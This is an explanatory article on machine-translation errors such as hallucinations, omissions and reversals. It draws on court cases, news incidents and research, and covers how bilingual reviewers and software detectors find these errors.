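American courts have examined several searches in which a police officer used Google Translate to ask a driver for permission. Their opinions are unusually detailed because the prosecution has to prove that the driver understood the question.

In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*, the US District Court for the District of Kansas considered a traffic stop from September 2017. The state trooper spoke no Spanish and the driver spoke very little English, so the trooper typed questions into a laptop and the driver read the Spanish translations on the screen. The trooper testified that he typed "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" The driver answered "yeah, yeah, go", and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

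Google Translate's Spanish for the first version was "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* means to search for something, whereas Spanish speakers would normally use *registrar* for searching a vehicle, so the driver may have read a question about looking for the car. Translated back into English, the sentence became "Can I find the car?" An interpreter testified that the Spanish was literally correct but was not the question the trooper meant to ask. The software chose the wrong sense of "search" but did not omit, add or reverse anything.

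Nobody saved what the trooper typed or what appeared on the screen, and the patrol car's camera recorded only what the two men said aloud, so the Spanish sentence is a reconstruction. Just before the driver agreed, he said in Spanish that something was "in front of the car because I'm going to look for it", followed by a word that could mean "how?" or "what do you mean?" This is consistent with him puzzling over *buscar*, but doesn't prove it. One interpreter counted nine times that the driver said he did not understand.

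The government argued that the trooper had reasonably relied on the software, and that someone who speaks no Spanish cannot check a human interpreter's work either. The court replied that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal. The trooper had also admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable. In June 2018, the court excluded the drugs from evidence.

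A Texas court had reached the opposite result in *Salas Antuna* in 2017, with almost the same Spanish. The officer in that case first asked in English while pointing to his eyes and the trunk of the car, and the driver opened it. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* describes an October 2021 ruling in which a federal judge in Pennsylvania agreed that Google Translate had not been good enough but still admitted the fentanyl the officer had found. Courts weigh a translation along with everything else that happened, so their rulings are a poor measure of how bad the translation was.

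The clearest omissions in a court case come from another Pennsylvania traffic stop, in December 2018, described in the state Superior Court's opinion in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates* (Dubow, 2021). The trooper and the driver passed a phone back and forth, each speaking into Google Translate. On the police recording, the driver gives long answers in Spanish. The app left many of them untranslated and reduced others to short nonsense, such as "see a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat".

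That sentence was garbled but probably not invented. A large toy bear and a suitcase were in the back of the car, so the driver was presumably describing his luggage. The translation model may not have caused the missing answers either. The app stopped recording and began translating whenever a speaker paused or the other man interrupted, so some of the Spanish may never have reached the model. Spoken translation can lose content at several stages, and the listener cannot tell which one failed.

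These failures were easy to notice, yet the trooper testified that he had no problem understanding the driver's responses. He had a Spanish-language consent form in his car but did not use it. He asked through the app to "see" the luggage, and the driver said yes. The driver later testified that he thought the trooper only wanted to see it. If the app translated "see" correctly, the most important misunderstanding came from the trooper's word choice.

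The trooper found about 39 pounds of marijuana. The trial court excluded it, partly because of the language barrier and partly because the trooper had kept the driver standing in the cold without a coat and never told him he could refuse. A panel of the Superior Court reversed that decision in September 2020. The court withdrew the panel's ruling two months later, and in December 2021 a larger group of its judges upheld the exclusion.

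### A disputed place name

On 10 February 2025, the Japanese public broadcaster NHK reported on China's reaction to a Japan-US summit. The report mentioned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims under the name Diaoyu. Some of the Chinese subtitles used the Chinese name, including in the phrase "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture", according to The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025). An NHK employee noticed, and the broadcaster shut down the whole multilingual subtitle service the same day.

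NHK's AI-based multilingual subtitle service had no human translator. English captions were made from the programme's audio, then software translated them and displayed the results live (Jiji Press, *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service*, 2025). The software used Google's translation function.

By most definitions, the subtitle contained no error of meaning, because Diaoyu is an ordinary Chinese name for the same islands. An annotator checking only whether the translation referred to the right place would have accepted it. But the choice of name also implies a position on who owns the islands. "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" combines China's name with Japan's claim, which neither government would do. A list of required names could have prevented this problem. NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, gave a broader reason for ending the service, saying that "unstable translations" had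 made it unsuitable for NHK.

This case also shows why the size of the reaction can be a poor measure of an error. The service had run since 2020 and ended over an acceptable Chinese word, while a dropped clause in the same subtitles might have drawn no comment.

### A fluent invention from Marathi

None of these cases is a clear example of a detached hallucination. The GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide, published a clear example in *Experiments With Machine Translation*, but it came from a test of a widely used open translation model and affected no one.

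The test began with an English sentence in which the UN Human Rights Office in Colombia called for dialogue about a group of strikers. Google Translate translated it into Marathi, an Indian language, and the open model translated the Marathi back into English. The output was about the United States, where "children are raised by their parents from the age of 11" and now serve at a Jehovah's Witnesses branch office. Apart from the strange remark about parents, it reads like a sentence from a real article, but a web search found no match.

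The same test in Azerbaijani also produced invented content, but it made little sense. In the translation, the "U.S.A." spoke of directors who said that "we were able to look for Braille, accommodations, and a dimension". The GDELT Project observes that readers would at least see that something was wrong with this translation.

Because Google Translate wrote the Marathi, the first translation may have caused some of the error, and the test doesn't show how the open model handles Marathi written by people. The religious subject may have come from the open model's training data, since religious publications are a common source of translated text in languages that have little else. That would fit the experiments in which models fell back on familiar text when they could not use the source, but nobody traced this sentence to its origin.

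### A chatbot's offer in an asylum appeal

LLM translators can add text that belongs to the conversation with the user, not the translation. This happened in October 2026 in evidence before the British tribunal that hears asylum appeals, in a case the barrister Matthew Lee describes in *AA v SOSHD* (2026).

A witness wrote a letter in Arabic to support a man's claim that he belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood. The English version ended with an offer that began "If you would like it adapted to a formal affidavit format" and proposed "more neutral wording". The judge noticed the offer and asked whether the witness had used AI. The witness said that ChatGPT had translated the letter and that his daughter had compared the English with the Arabic to check that the meaning was the same.

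The offer has no basis in the Arabic, so it is a hallucination under the wider definitions, like the "Certainly!" that Vasileva and Sim found at the start of some translations. It misled nobody about the man's politics, but neither the daughter, who knew both languages, nor the solicitors who filed the letter caught it. The daughter may have overlooked it, or she may have checked only whether all the witness's own points were there. Such a check can miss added text even when it confirms that nothing was left out.

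The other side did not argue that the letter deserved less weight because of the AI translation. Only another comparison with the Arabic could establish whether the letter, apart from the stray sentence, was translated accurately.

### Wikipedia

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of LLMs. In 2026, Wikipedia editors restricted its translators after finding content that the cited sources did not support. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles*, a draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family cited a page of a book that does not mention the family, and an article on the French Senate election of 1879 had new paragraphs whose sources were about something else.

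Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who found these errors, checked the first few translations on a list rather than searching for the worst examples. Lebleu also found swapped sources and unsourced sentences that nobody had explained.

OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, disputes part of this account. In *Ten thousand translated articles*, written under his Wikipedia username, 7804j, he says that a translator deliberately added the material in the most serious case. He calls this "an editorial decision that went wrong" and not a mistranslation, although he accepts that the AI draft made it easier to miss. If he is right, the headline's "hallucinations" is the wrong word for that case. A reader with only the published article cannot tell whether a person or a model added a paragraph, and the paragraph is unsupported either way.

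Zimmermann also reports that users flagged such problems in well under 1% of OKA's 10,000 articles. This figure measures complaints rather than errors, since it depends on how many articles anyone checked.

OKA's own audit is more informative. It compared the AI drafts of 119 articles in ten language pairs with the published versions. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* that translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text. Three out of four corrections fixed errors that the AI had introduced, and between 5% and 6% of these errors changed the meaning. Zimmermann concludes that nobody should publish such drafts without review.

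The audit could count only the errors that translators corrected. If the model dropped a sentence and the translator didn't notice, the omission would not appear in the figures. The translators also seem to have worked slowly, spending 1,068 hours on the 119 articles, or about nine hours on each. An OKA job advertisement quoted by 404 Media mentions 5 to 20 articles a week for up to 40 hours of work, which is two to eight hours per article at full time. This comparison is rough, because Zimmermann says there is no fixed quota and, according to the advertisement, the number depends on the size of the articles. Still, the audited articles may have been checked more carefully than most.

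Under the new rules, editors will block an OKA translator who adds unsupported content after receiving four warnings about it within six months. OKA now uses a second LLM to compare each translation with its source.

### Medical and legal documents

Hospitals were among the first places where researchers audited machine translations of real documents. Khoong and colleagues (2019) and Taira and colleagues (2021) had people who knew the languages check Google Translate's versions of instructions for patients leaving an emergency department. Accuracy depended heavily on the language, with Spanish doing better than Chinese in the first audit and much better than Armenian in the second. Khoong and colleagues judged that some of the errors could have seriously harmed a patient. Both audits are now historical because they tested older versions of the service, but the researchers avoided a weakness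 of the individual cases by choosing the texts before looking for errors.

Colliander reports that the translator Carol Bereuter told the BBC about a more recent medical error, in which an AI translation turned the Greek letter μ, for "micro", into "milli". A dose of 50 micrograms would become 50 milligrams, a thousand times as much. Like a lost "not", the error changes almost none of the text, but it is easier to detect because a program or a careful reader can compare every number and unit in the two documents without understanding the surrounding sentences.

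Another translator, Ariella Baltié, found two serious errors near the beginning of an AI translation of a French legal document. The AI translated *le demandeur*, the claimant in a lawsuit, as "the requester". It also mistranslated *Madame X, épouse Y*, which identifies a woman as the wife of Y, as a statement that she marries Y. *Épouse* can be either the noun "wife" or a form of the verb "to marry". The translated sentence is grammatical and names the right two people, but it describes a marriage taking place, which the original does not.

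Bereuter believes that such errors have become harder to find because AI translations now sound natural. Her experience supports the idea that fluency hides errors, although translators who check machine output will naturally remember the ones they nearly missed. Her experience is not evidence that fluency causes the errors.

### Which errors come to light

Mistranslation led to an arrest and to disputed searches in these cases, but they cannot show how often such things happen. Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander. At 20 words per sentence, that is 50 billion sentences, so if one in a million contained a serious error, there would be 50,000 serious errors a month. By contrast, three of the four main cases in an October 2026 Professional Interpreter article collecting the most alarming true stories dated from 2017 and 2018.

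MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reports that GCTranslate, a translation tool for Canada's federal government, made a large number of errors in its first six months. Comparing GCTranslate with another system would require knowing how much text it had translated and how thoroughly anyone had checked it.

The errors that became public were also unusually easy to discover. The judge in the asylum appeal could see from the English alone that the last sentence was out of place. Lebleu could check the cited book without reading the original French article. The Kansas and Pennsylvania drivers had lawyers with a strong reason to examine every word, and interpreters who could explain the Spanish.

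A quiet omission leaves none of these clues. When a paragraph is missing from a translated encyclopedia article, there is no footnote to check, and a witness letter that lacks one qualification still reads as complete. The omissions in the Carmenates case came to light because a police camera had recorded the Spanish, so anyone could hear a long answer followed by no translation. Omissions were more common than additions in most of the professional annotations that counted both, yet they are rare among the public cases, most likely because few people compare the translation with the original.

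Even an obvious mistranslation may need a bilingual reader to explain it. *Trust tech translation?* (Holderness, 2026), which warns readers not to trust machine translation, reproduces an English translation that Facebook offered in September 2026 for a Welsh post by the BBC. The translation said that two farmers had "completed an ethnic harvesting challenge" and raised money "to remember two of the victims". A social media user pointed out that the story was about a 24-hour sheep-shearing marathon for charity. The post's web address contains the Welsh words *her gneifio eithriadol*, an "exceptional shearing challenge", so "ethnic" and "harvesting" are mistranslations. "Victims" is more serious because it suggests a crime or a disaster. Only the rest of the Welsh post could show where that word came from. Holderness had to ask a Welsh speaker to check the correction.

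## How a bilingual reader checks a translation

Comparing the source with the translation is the most direct way to find hallucinations, omissions and reversals, but professional translators who did this in experiments missed many errors, including a lost negation.

### How fluency affects trust

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how people react to different kinds of translation error. They showed 89 adults in the United States five English translations of news passages. After each one, participants rated their trust in the translation system, saw a human translation of the same passage, and rated the system again. Only the fourth translation differed between groups. A control group of 29 people saw another good translation, 32 people saw a clumsy one, and 28 saw a fluent one that changed the meaning.

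The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, although trust recovered after the next good translation. The misleading translation had no statistically significant effect compared with the control group. Participants rated their trust in that translation at 3.00 before they saw the human version and 3.11 afterwards.

Martindale and Carpuat expected misleading translations to damage trust more than clumsy ones. Their results suggest the opposite, but come from a small pilot study with one example of each kind of error. The survey did not test whether participants understood the human translation, so some may not have noticed that the two versions conflicted. Participants also lost nothing by trusting a wrong translation, unlike someone who acts on one.

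Neural systems produce fluent but wrong translations more often than the older statistical systems did. *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation* (Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues, 2019) compared 18 systems of each type on talks translated into English from six languages. The researchers' software flagged output that looked fluent but had little in common with the reference translation. It consistently flagged more neural than statistical output, but always less than 2% of the output. The highest rate came from a neural Chinese–English system trained on other kinds of text. That system translated a sentence about crows teaching their young as "i'm afraid i'm not going to have to go to bed". Further training on talks lowered the rate.

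These rates cover only extreme cases. The researchers set their threshold using pairs of unrelated sentences, so a flagged translation had to differ from the reference about as much as a random sentence would. A translation that had lost only a "not" would have passed. The software also tended to overrate fluency, which probably made the rates too high.

### What bilingual checkers miss

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation by comparing it with the source. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch, then had professional translators post-edit the texts. The six translators (three per language) who worked without software that highlights suspected errors changed the planted errors in only 44% of cases.

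| Planted error | Editors who changed it, out of six |
|---|---|
| Added content | 6 |
| Wrong number | 4 |
| Verb changed to its opposite | 4 |
| Negation removed | 3 |
| Two numbers swapped | 1 |
| Wrong acronym (four errors) | 0, 0, 0 and 1 |

The removed negation was in a medical abstract. The English says "no significant differences were found", while the altered translation says there were significant differences. Three of the six editors left this reversal in place.

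The differences between the rows are uncertain because there were six editors and usually one example of each error. The editors also left many of the system's own errors uncorrected. Other translators marked errors in 148 passages before and after editing. On average, editing without highlights reduced the number of major errors from 55 to 19 in Italian and from 39 to 24 in Dutch.

Readers who know the subject may catch more translation errors. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who edited French machine translations of research abstracts about language technology. Four translators and linguists left 131 faulty passages unchanged, about 37% of those the researchers identified. Sixteen subject experts left 68, or about 19%. But the researchers had encouraged the experts to edit abstracts of their own papers, so many of them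 would have known what the text should say without reading the English. The experts also introduced more errors of meaning while editing, and omission was among their five most common errors. The comparison covers only 24 machine translations.

In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026) had 20 students edit ChatGPT's Spanish translation of a short German news report on inflation. The students tended to trust fluent text even when it subtly distorted the meaning. They also introduced errors, which made up 21% of the 132 errors and changes the researchers recorded. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) likewise found that post-editing reduced the total number of errors but made some passages worse. A checker should therefore be able to say what is wrong with a phrase before changing it.

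An older comparison suggests that neural output made errors harder to spot. Yamada repeated a 2014 experiment in which students had corrected Google's statistical translation of a text, this time using Google's neural translation. The students' final versions contained fewer errors than before, but they had corrected a smaller share of the machine's errors. Fluency may have hidden the errors, or the better system may have made only the more difficult ones.

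Professional annotators also miss errors, even though their whole task is to find them. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), translators who regularly do this work marked errors in news translations. Each then reviewed some already marked translations without being told who had marked them. When the marks were their own, the annotators deleted about 10% of them and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German.

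Annotators often marked different words. Agreement between first attempts was only 0.31 to 0.35, on a scale where 1 means that two people marked exactly the same characters with the same severity. It rose to between 0.36 and 0.39 when both people's annotations had been reviewed. These figures include errors of grammar and style, so they don't show how well annotators agree on serious changes of meaning.

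Riley and colleagues also inserted false error marks at random places. The annotators left 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German, and one annotator left 79% unchanged. Some annotators apparently rely too much on earlier marks, so a second checker may do better to read both texts before looking at the first checker's corrections.

### Which text to read first

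Ipsen and Dam (2016), in *Translation Revision*, had nine people who were finishing or had just finished a translation degree each revise the same human translation of a Spanish phone advertisement into Danish. The translation contained 45 known errors, and the revisers noticed 51% of them overall. They noticed 85% of the grammatical errors but only 50% of the inaccuracies and 50% of the missing content.

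The five revisers who looked at the target text first found between 49% and 80% of the errors, and the four who looked at the source first found between 38% and 47%. The gap was wider for inaccuracies and missing content, where the target-first group found 26 of 40 (65%) and the source-first group 10 of 32 (31%). Without the best reviser, the target-first group still found 59%. But there were only nine revisers, and because they chose their own methods, the more skilled ones may have preferred to start with the target.

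Ipsen and Dam cite two arguments from a revision handbook for reading the translation before the source. The source's wording can make it harder for revisers to judge the language of the translation, and reading the translation first lets them see it as its users will. These arguments mostly concern language and style. Revisers who have just read the source may also miss errors of meaning because they know what the translation should say and read that meaning into it.

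Revisers still need the source text. *Empirical studies of revision* describes an experiment in which 14 professionals revised 23 translations with the source and, a few days later, without it. They did better with the source, even though they already knew the texts when they revised without it. According to Ipsen and Dam, the original researchers called revision without the source "even less helpful than no revision".

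The three best revisers in the Danish experiment checked the source only when something in the translation seemed doubtful. That is risky with fluent machine translation, because a believable invention raises no doubt. It is safer to read each translated sentence first and then always compare it with the source.

### The check, step by step

The following procedure has a step for each kind of error. None of these experiments tested this exact sequence.

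1. Match the sentences. Pair each source sentence with its translation, allowing for sentences that the translation splits or joins. Look for any sentence without a partner.
2. Account for every source clause in the target. Include short phrases that limit a claim, such as "only", "at present" or "in some cases". A clause with no counterpart may be an omission.
3. Trace every target clause back to the source. A phrase with no counterpart may be a hallucination.
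4. Compare the meaning of the matched clauses. Check negation, conditions, numbers and units, names, and who does what to whom. A difference here may be a reversal.
5. Decide whether each leftover word or phrase is an error. An addition is legitimate explicitation if the source, read in context, supports it. A missing phrase is harmless if the rest of the target still conveys its meaning.

Steps 2 and 3 compare the same texts, but neither can replace the other. A checker who only looks for a counterpart to each source clause can miss phrases that the translation added. Tracing the translation back to the source can catch those additions but miss omissions, because every word of a translation may have support in the source even when half the content is gone.

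A reader who follows both steps can still miss a reversal, because a reversed clause has a counterpart in the other text. In the Pali verse about Māra's daughters, for example, the reader can find the error only by comparing who does what to whom in each version.

### A worked example

In this made-up example, the English instructions for a medicine are "Do not take more than two tablets in 24 hours unless your doctor tells you to. Stop if a rash appears." The Spanish translation is "Tome no menos de dos comprimidos en 24 horas con abundante agua. Deje de tomarlo si aparece una erupción."

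| English source | Spanish target | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Do not take more than two tablets | Tome no menos de dos comprimidos ("take no fewer than two tablets") | Reversal, found in step 4 |
| in 24 hours | en 24 horas | Match |
| unless your doctor tells you to | Nothing | Omission, found in step 2 |
| Nothing | con abundante agua ("with plenty of water") | Hallucination, found in step 3 |
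| Stop | Deje de tomarlo ("stop taking it") | Legitimate expansion, accepted in step 5 |
| if a rash appears | si aparece una erupción | Match |

The reader finds nothing wrong in step 1, since both texts have two sentences in the same order. Their lengths are also similar, at 21 words in English and 19 in Spanish, partly because the invented words about water offset some of the missing text.

In step 2, the checker looks for each part of the English in the Spanish. The dose, the period, the instruction to stop and the rash all have counterparts, but the doctor's exception does not. In step 3, the checker looks for each part of the Spanish in the English and finds two phrases without an exact counterpart, "con abundante agua" and "de tomarlo".

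The checker finds the most dangerous error in step 4. The English sets a maximum of two tablets in 24 hours, but the Spanish sets a minimum of two, so someone who took eight in a day would be following the Spanish instructions. Both versions contain a negative word and the numbers 2 and 24, so a checker who compared only negations and numbers would miss the error. To catch it, the checker has to work out which doses each sentence allows.

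In step 5, the checker accepts "de tomarlo" because the English clearly means that the patient should stop taking the medicine. The advice about water is an error because nothing in the English supports it, although it is common for tablets and may be good advice. The missing exception is also an error, because patients cannot learn from any other part of the Spanish that a doctor may change the limit.

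A corrected version is "No tome más de dos comprimidos en 24 horas, salvo que su médico se lo indique. Deje de tomarlo si aparece una erupción."

### How professionals record errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the most widely used scheme for labelling translation errors by category and severity. In the tablet example, annotators would record a mistranslation for the minimum dose, an omission for the doctor's exception and an addition for the water.

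The definitions can include the judgement made in step 5. In the version that Sarti and colleagues used, extra information counts as an addition only if it changes or distorts the message, and missing information as an omission only if it matters to the message. So "de tomarlo" would not count as an error.

Severity levels vary between versions. Riley and colleagues used only major and minor, while Minder and colleagues gave 0 points for a neutral error, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for critical. They calculated the quality score as:

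score = 100 − 100 × (total points / number of source words)

If an annotator rates the reversed dose as critical, the missing exception as major and the water as minor, the errors total 31 points and the 21-word example scores about −48. A 2,000-word leaflet with only the same three errors would score 98.45, even though patients would still read that they should take at least two tablets. Such scores are useful for comparing translation systems, but anyone deciding whether to publish a text needs to know whether it contains even one critical error.

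Error span annotation is similar to MQM but cheaper. The main difference, Riley and colleagues explain, is that annotators mark errors and their severity but do not choose a category. This saves time, and the scheme's developers say it also lets people without expert training do the work. The drawback for studying unfaithful translations is that the annotations do not show whether a severe error is a reversal, a hallucination or an unreadable sentence.

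### What the standards require

ISO 17100, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for translation services (ISO, 2015), was confirmed in 2020. It requires translators to check their own work and a second person to then revise it against the source. ISO (2019) describes revision as examining "the entire target language content against the source language content". Consulting the source only when in doubt would not meet that description. Read literally, though, the description starts from the translation, so revisers also need to work from the source to find omissions.

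ISO 17100 does not cover machine translation followed by post-editing, according to ISO's summary of the standard. A separate standard, ISO 18587, covers full post-editing, which aims for a result comparable to a human translation. Post-editors also work from both texts. For *LangMark* (2025), a collection of post-edited translations, the first instruction to the professionals was to compare the source with the machine's suggestion.

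The translation industry has not settled whether post-editing should count as revision. ATC, a British association of translation companies, lists this among the questions for the next update of ISO 17100. One bilingual person is enough if it does, but if post-editing counts as producing the first translation, a second person still has to compare the result with the source. Professional post-editors missed errors in the experiments, which supports having a second reader, at least for texts where a mistake could cause serious harm.

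### The cost in time

A full comparison is slow. Ipsen and Dam gave their revisers 40 minutes for 514 words, or about 13 words a minute, and the revisers still found only about half of the errors. At that pace, a 10,000-word report would take 13 hours. Experienced revisers often have less time per page, as Ipsen and Dam point out, but they may also work faster.

Checking a translation without reading the source may not save much time. Ipsen and Dam cite an experiment by Robert and Van Waes in which reading only the translation was not significantly faster than comparing it with the source, and gave worse results.

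A second reader roughly doubles the cost but may not double the benefit. If two people each found half of the errors independently, together they would find 75%. But some errors are hard for everyone to find. Sarti and colleagues planted wrong acronyms, and all six editors who worked without highlights left the same three unchanged, so a seventh similar editor might not have helped. Someone with different knowledge, such as a doctor checking a medical text, might notice other errors.

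When time is short, a checker can compare the riskiest passages first, such as the doses, warnings and exceptions in a medicine leaflet. This can prevent some of the worst harm, but the checker will still know little about the accuracy of the rest of the text.

### When nobody reads both languages

Without a bilingual reader, people have to rely on whether a translation seems believable. *Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021) measured how well this works. In the study, 63 translators judged talks that neural systems had translated into English from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. They first rated each passage without the source, for fluency and for how likely it was to match the original meaning. They then saw the source and rated adequacy.

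Believability correlated more strongly with fluency (0.94) than with adequacy (0.73). Of the passages with below-average adequacy, 22% had above-average believability. This share was highest for Arabic, at 26%, although the Arabic system had the most training data. More data may make a system's remaining errors more convincing, but three systems are too few to establish this.

The translators did not believe every fluent translation. They rejected "we need a human body. we should eat it", which is grammatical but absurd. They were more willing to believe "this is my lady", an equally inadequate translation of another passage. The participants were professional translators, so the results may not apply to people with less language experience.

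Someone who cannot read the source can compare details such as digits, names and the number of paragraphs, and can get further clues from software checks and back-translation. But in the tablet example, the digits and sentence count match, the advice about water sounds sensible, and the warning about a rash is correct. A patient who reads only Spanish would have little reason to suspect that the original sets a maximum dose.

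## How well software checks find these errors

A patient who reads only Spanish cannot check the tablet instructions against the English, but software can check every sentence a system translates. The software may miss real errors, which lowers its recall (the share of real errors it flags), or flag good translations, which lowers its precision (the share of its flags that are real errors).

High precision is hard to reach when errors are rare. Wu and colleagues confirmed hallucinations in about 0.03% of translations by commercial LLMs. At that rate, a check that catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 1% of the other translations would raise 270 correct alarms and 9,997 false ones per million translations, so its precision would be below 3%. A test set in which half the translations are bad would hide this problem. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), which presents a hallucination detector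 for Sinhala–English translation, therefore advises developers who tune thresholds on balanced artificial data to reset them before using them on real output.

### The model's own confidence

The check that needs the least computation flags translations whose target words have a low average log-probability, a measure of the model's confidence. The model has already calculated these log-probabilities while translating.

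Guerreiro and colleagues compared this score with other detectors on a dedicated German–English model. They selected 3,415 translations from about 1.3 million, choosing ones that at least one detector rated as highly suspicious. Even so, 60% were correct and only 294 were hallucinations. The model's confidence found more hallucinations than any other method that works without a reference translation, and did about as well as COMET, which needs one.

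More specialised checks did worse. One flagged translations in which phrases recur more often than in the source. All 32 flagged translations were oscillatory hallucinations, but the check missed 54 others. Another flagged identical translations of different sources, but 18 of the 47 flagged translations were correct.

One sentence strongly influences these results. Vasileva and Sim, who reused part of the collection, counted "The staff were very friendly and helpful" 104 times, so a detector that recognises this one failure will score well.

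Confidence is also an average, so two improbable words in a long sentence barely change it. An omission may not lower it at all if the remaining words are all probable. The check requires the model's probabilities, which someone who receives only the finished text does not have. A model can also assign high probability to a wrong translation. The Sinhala–English detector in *Fact over Fiction*, trained on 45,000 artificial examples, flagged fluent hallucinations that the translation models' confidence had missed. Its precision on natural translations is unknown because nobody has annotated them.

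### Quality estimation and sentence similarity

Quality estimation programs are separate neural networks, trained on translations that people have scored. In the German–English comparison, one such program, COMET-QE, found fewer than half as many hallucinations as the model's confidence did, and it missed almost all the fully detached ones. It was much better at finding repetition and less severe errors. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that such programs are trained on too few terrible translations to learn how to score them. Newer programs penalise very bad translations, but in experiments by Wang and colleagues the scores were unreliable for partial errors.

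Cross-lingual sentence similarity works differently. An encoder trained on many languages turns the source and the target into vectors u and v, and the software measures the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The result is close to 1 if the vectors point in nearly the same direction, which should happen when the sentences have similar meanings. The vector for a remark about hotel staff should therefore be far from the vector for a German sentence about opening windows. But each vector summarises a whole sentence, so a small change that stays on topic may barely alter it. Vasileva and Sim found that LaBSE, a widely used encoder, could not adequately detect slight additions that fit the subject.

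In principle, entailment models are better suited to detecting such changes. They estimate whether one sentence follows logically from another, and software can apply them in both directions. If a translation adds a fact, it no longer follows from the source; if it omits one, the source no longer follows from the translation; and if it reverses the meaning, neither follows from the other.

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* compared an entailment model with LLMs on translations between English and French and between English and German, using 100 examples per direction. Each example paired a good translation with a bad one, and the software had to pick the bad one. The best LLM beat the entailment model in every direction except French to English. Users normally need to judge a single translation, which is harder than choosing the worse of two.

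### Results that did not hold in other languages

Dale and colleagues used the 18 translation directions in HalOmi to test whether results from German–English apply to other language pairs. They scored each detector by how often it ranked the more seriously flawed of two translations as more suspicious, so guessing would score 0.5. For hallucinations, the best scores were 0.89 in widely used languages and 0.79 in directions involving Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba.

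Several methods that had beaten the model's confidence on German–English did not beat it on average across the 18 directions. Most external programs did much worse in the languages with little training text, and the entailment model fell almost to chance. Signals from inside the translation model, such as its confidence and source contribution, declined less. Dale and colleagues attribute the difference to the external programs' lack of training data in these languages. The exception was BLASER 2.0-QE, an external program built on an encoder for a very large number of languages, which matched the best detectors in widely used languages and beat them in the others. Internal signals therefore have an advantage only where the external program is poorly trained in the language.

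Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, then tested eight LLMs as judges on 16 of these directions. They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correctly flagged and correctly passed translations, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of missed errors. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. Simple accuracy would be misleading here because 141 of the 148 translations in the English–Russian data have no hallucination. Software that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time, but its MCC would count as 0.

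In widely used languages, Llama 3 70B scored 0.63 and BLASER 2.0-QE scored 0.46. The LLMs' advantage mostly disappeared in languages with little training text, where the best LLM, Claude Sonnet, did about as well as BLASER. In translations from Yoruba to Spanish, BLASER and six of the other methods did about as well as guessing. Benkirane and colleagues chose their instructions and thresholds using only German–English translations, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage in the other languages.

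All these LLMs are now old, and HalOmi contains output from a dedicated translation model. That model's worst failures are often easier to recognise than a few plausible but wrong words in an LLM's otherwise good translation.

### Small additions in commercial translation

Vasileva and Sim developed two checks for LLM translations at Language Weaver, a commercial provider. One was a quality estimation model trained on about 850,000 annotated translations in 29 language pairs. They trained it further on artificial examples of added content, which is training that general programs lack.

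The other check, CheckAlign, uses word alignment, in which a program links each target word to the source words it corresponds to. CheckAlign flags the translation if two or more target words in a row have no link. In the Dutch sentence about North Korea, for example, *van Noord-Korea* should trigger a flag because the English contains only "its".

The hardest test consisted of 197 English–Italian translations, of which 22 contained small, plausible additions.

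| Result | Quality estimation | Word alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Additions found | 4 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| False alarms | 0 of 175 | 59 of 175 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Recall | 0.18 | 0.77 |

Quality estimation missed most of the additions because it gives each sentence a single score. Two extra words may not lower the score of a fluent, complete translation enough to trigger a flag. The perfect precision is less impressive than it looks because it is based on only four flags.

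Word alignment examines each word separately, so a short addition can stand out even in a long sentence. But it can also raise false alarms, because languages often use different numbers of words for the same idea. In one sentence about children who "get" 56 dinosaur-themed pieces, the verb was translated into Italian as *avranno a disposizione*, roughly "will have at their disposal". The aligner failed to link the whole phrase to the single English word and wrongly flagged an error.

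Other cases were hard to classify. In one, the Italian translation of "keeping our fingers crossed" adds *e speriamo* ("and we hope"). Crossing one's fingers already expresses hope, so even a careful reader could hesitate to call this an addition.

Only 3 of the 59 false alarms were strictly explicitation. Most came from faulty alignment or ordinary differences in phrasing, so a better aligner would probably help more than a way to recognise explicitation. But the test translations date from 2023, and explicitation may cause a larger share of false alarms in newer output. The alignment check flagged the expansions of "NSW" and "A&E", which both came from newer LLMs.

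According to Vasileva and Sim, the check missed five additions because they were only one word long. For example, one translation added *mozzafiato* ("breathtaking") to a description of a sea view. Flagging single unlinked words would catch more of these additions but cause too many false alarms. Their examples of misses also include the two-word addition *e luminoso* ("and bright"), so the aligner presumably linked one of those words to something in the English.

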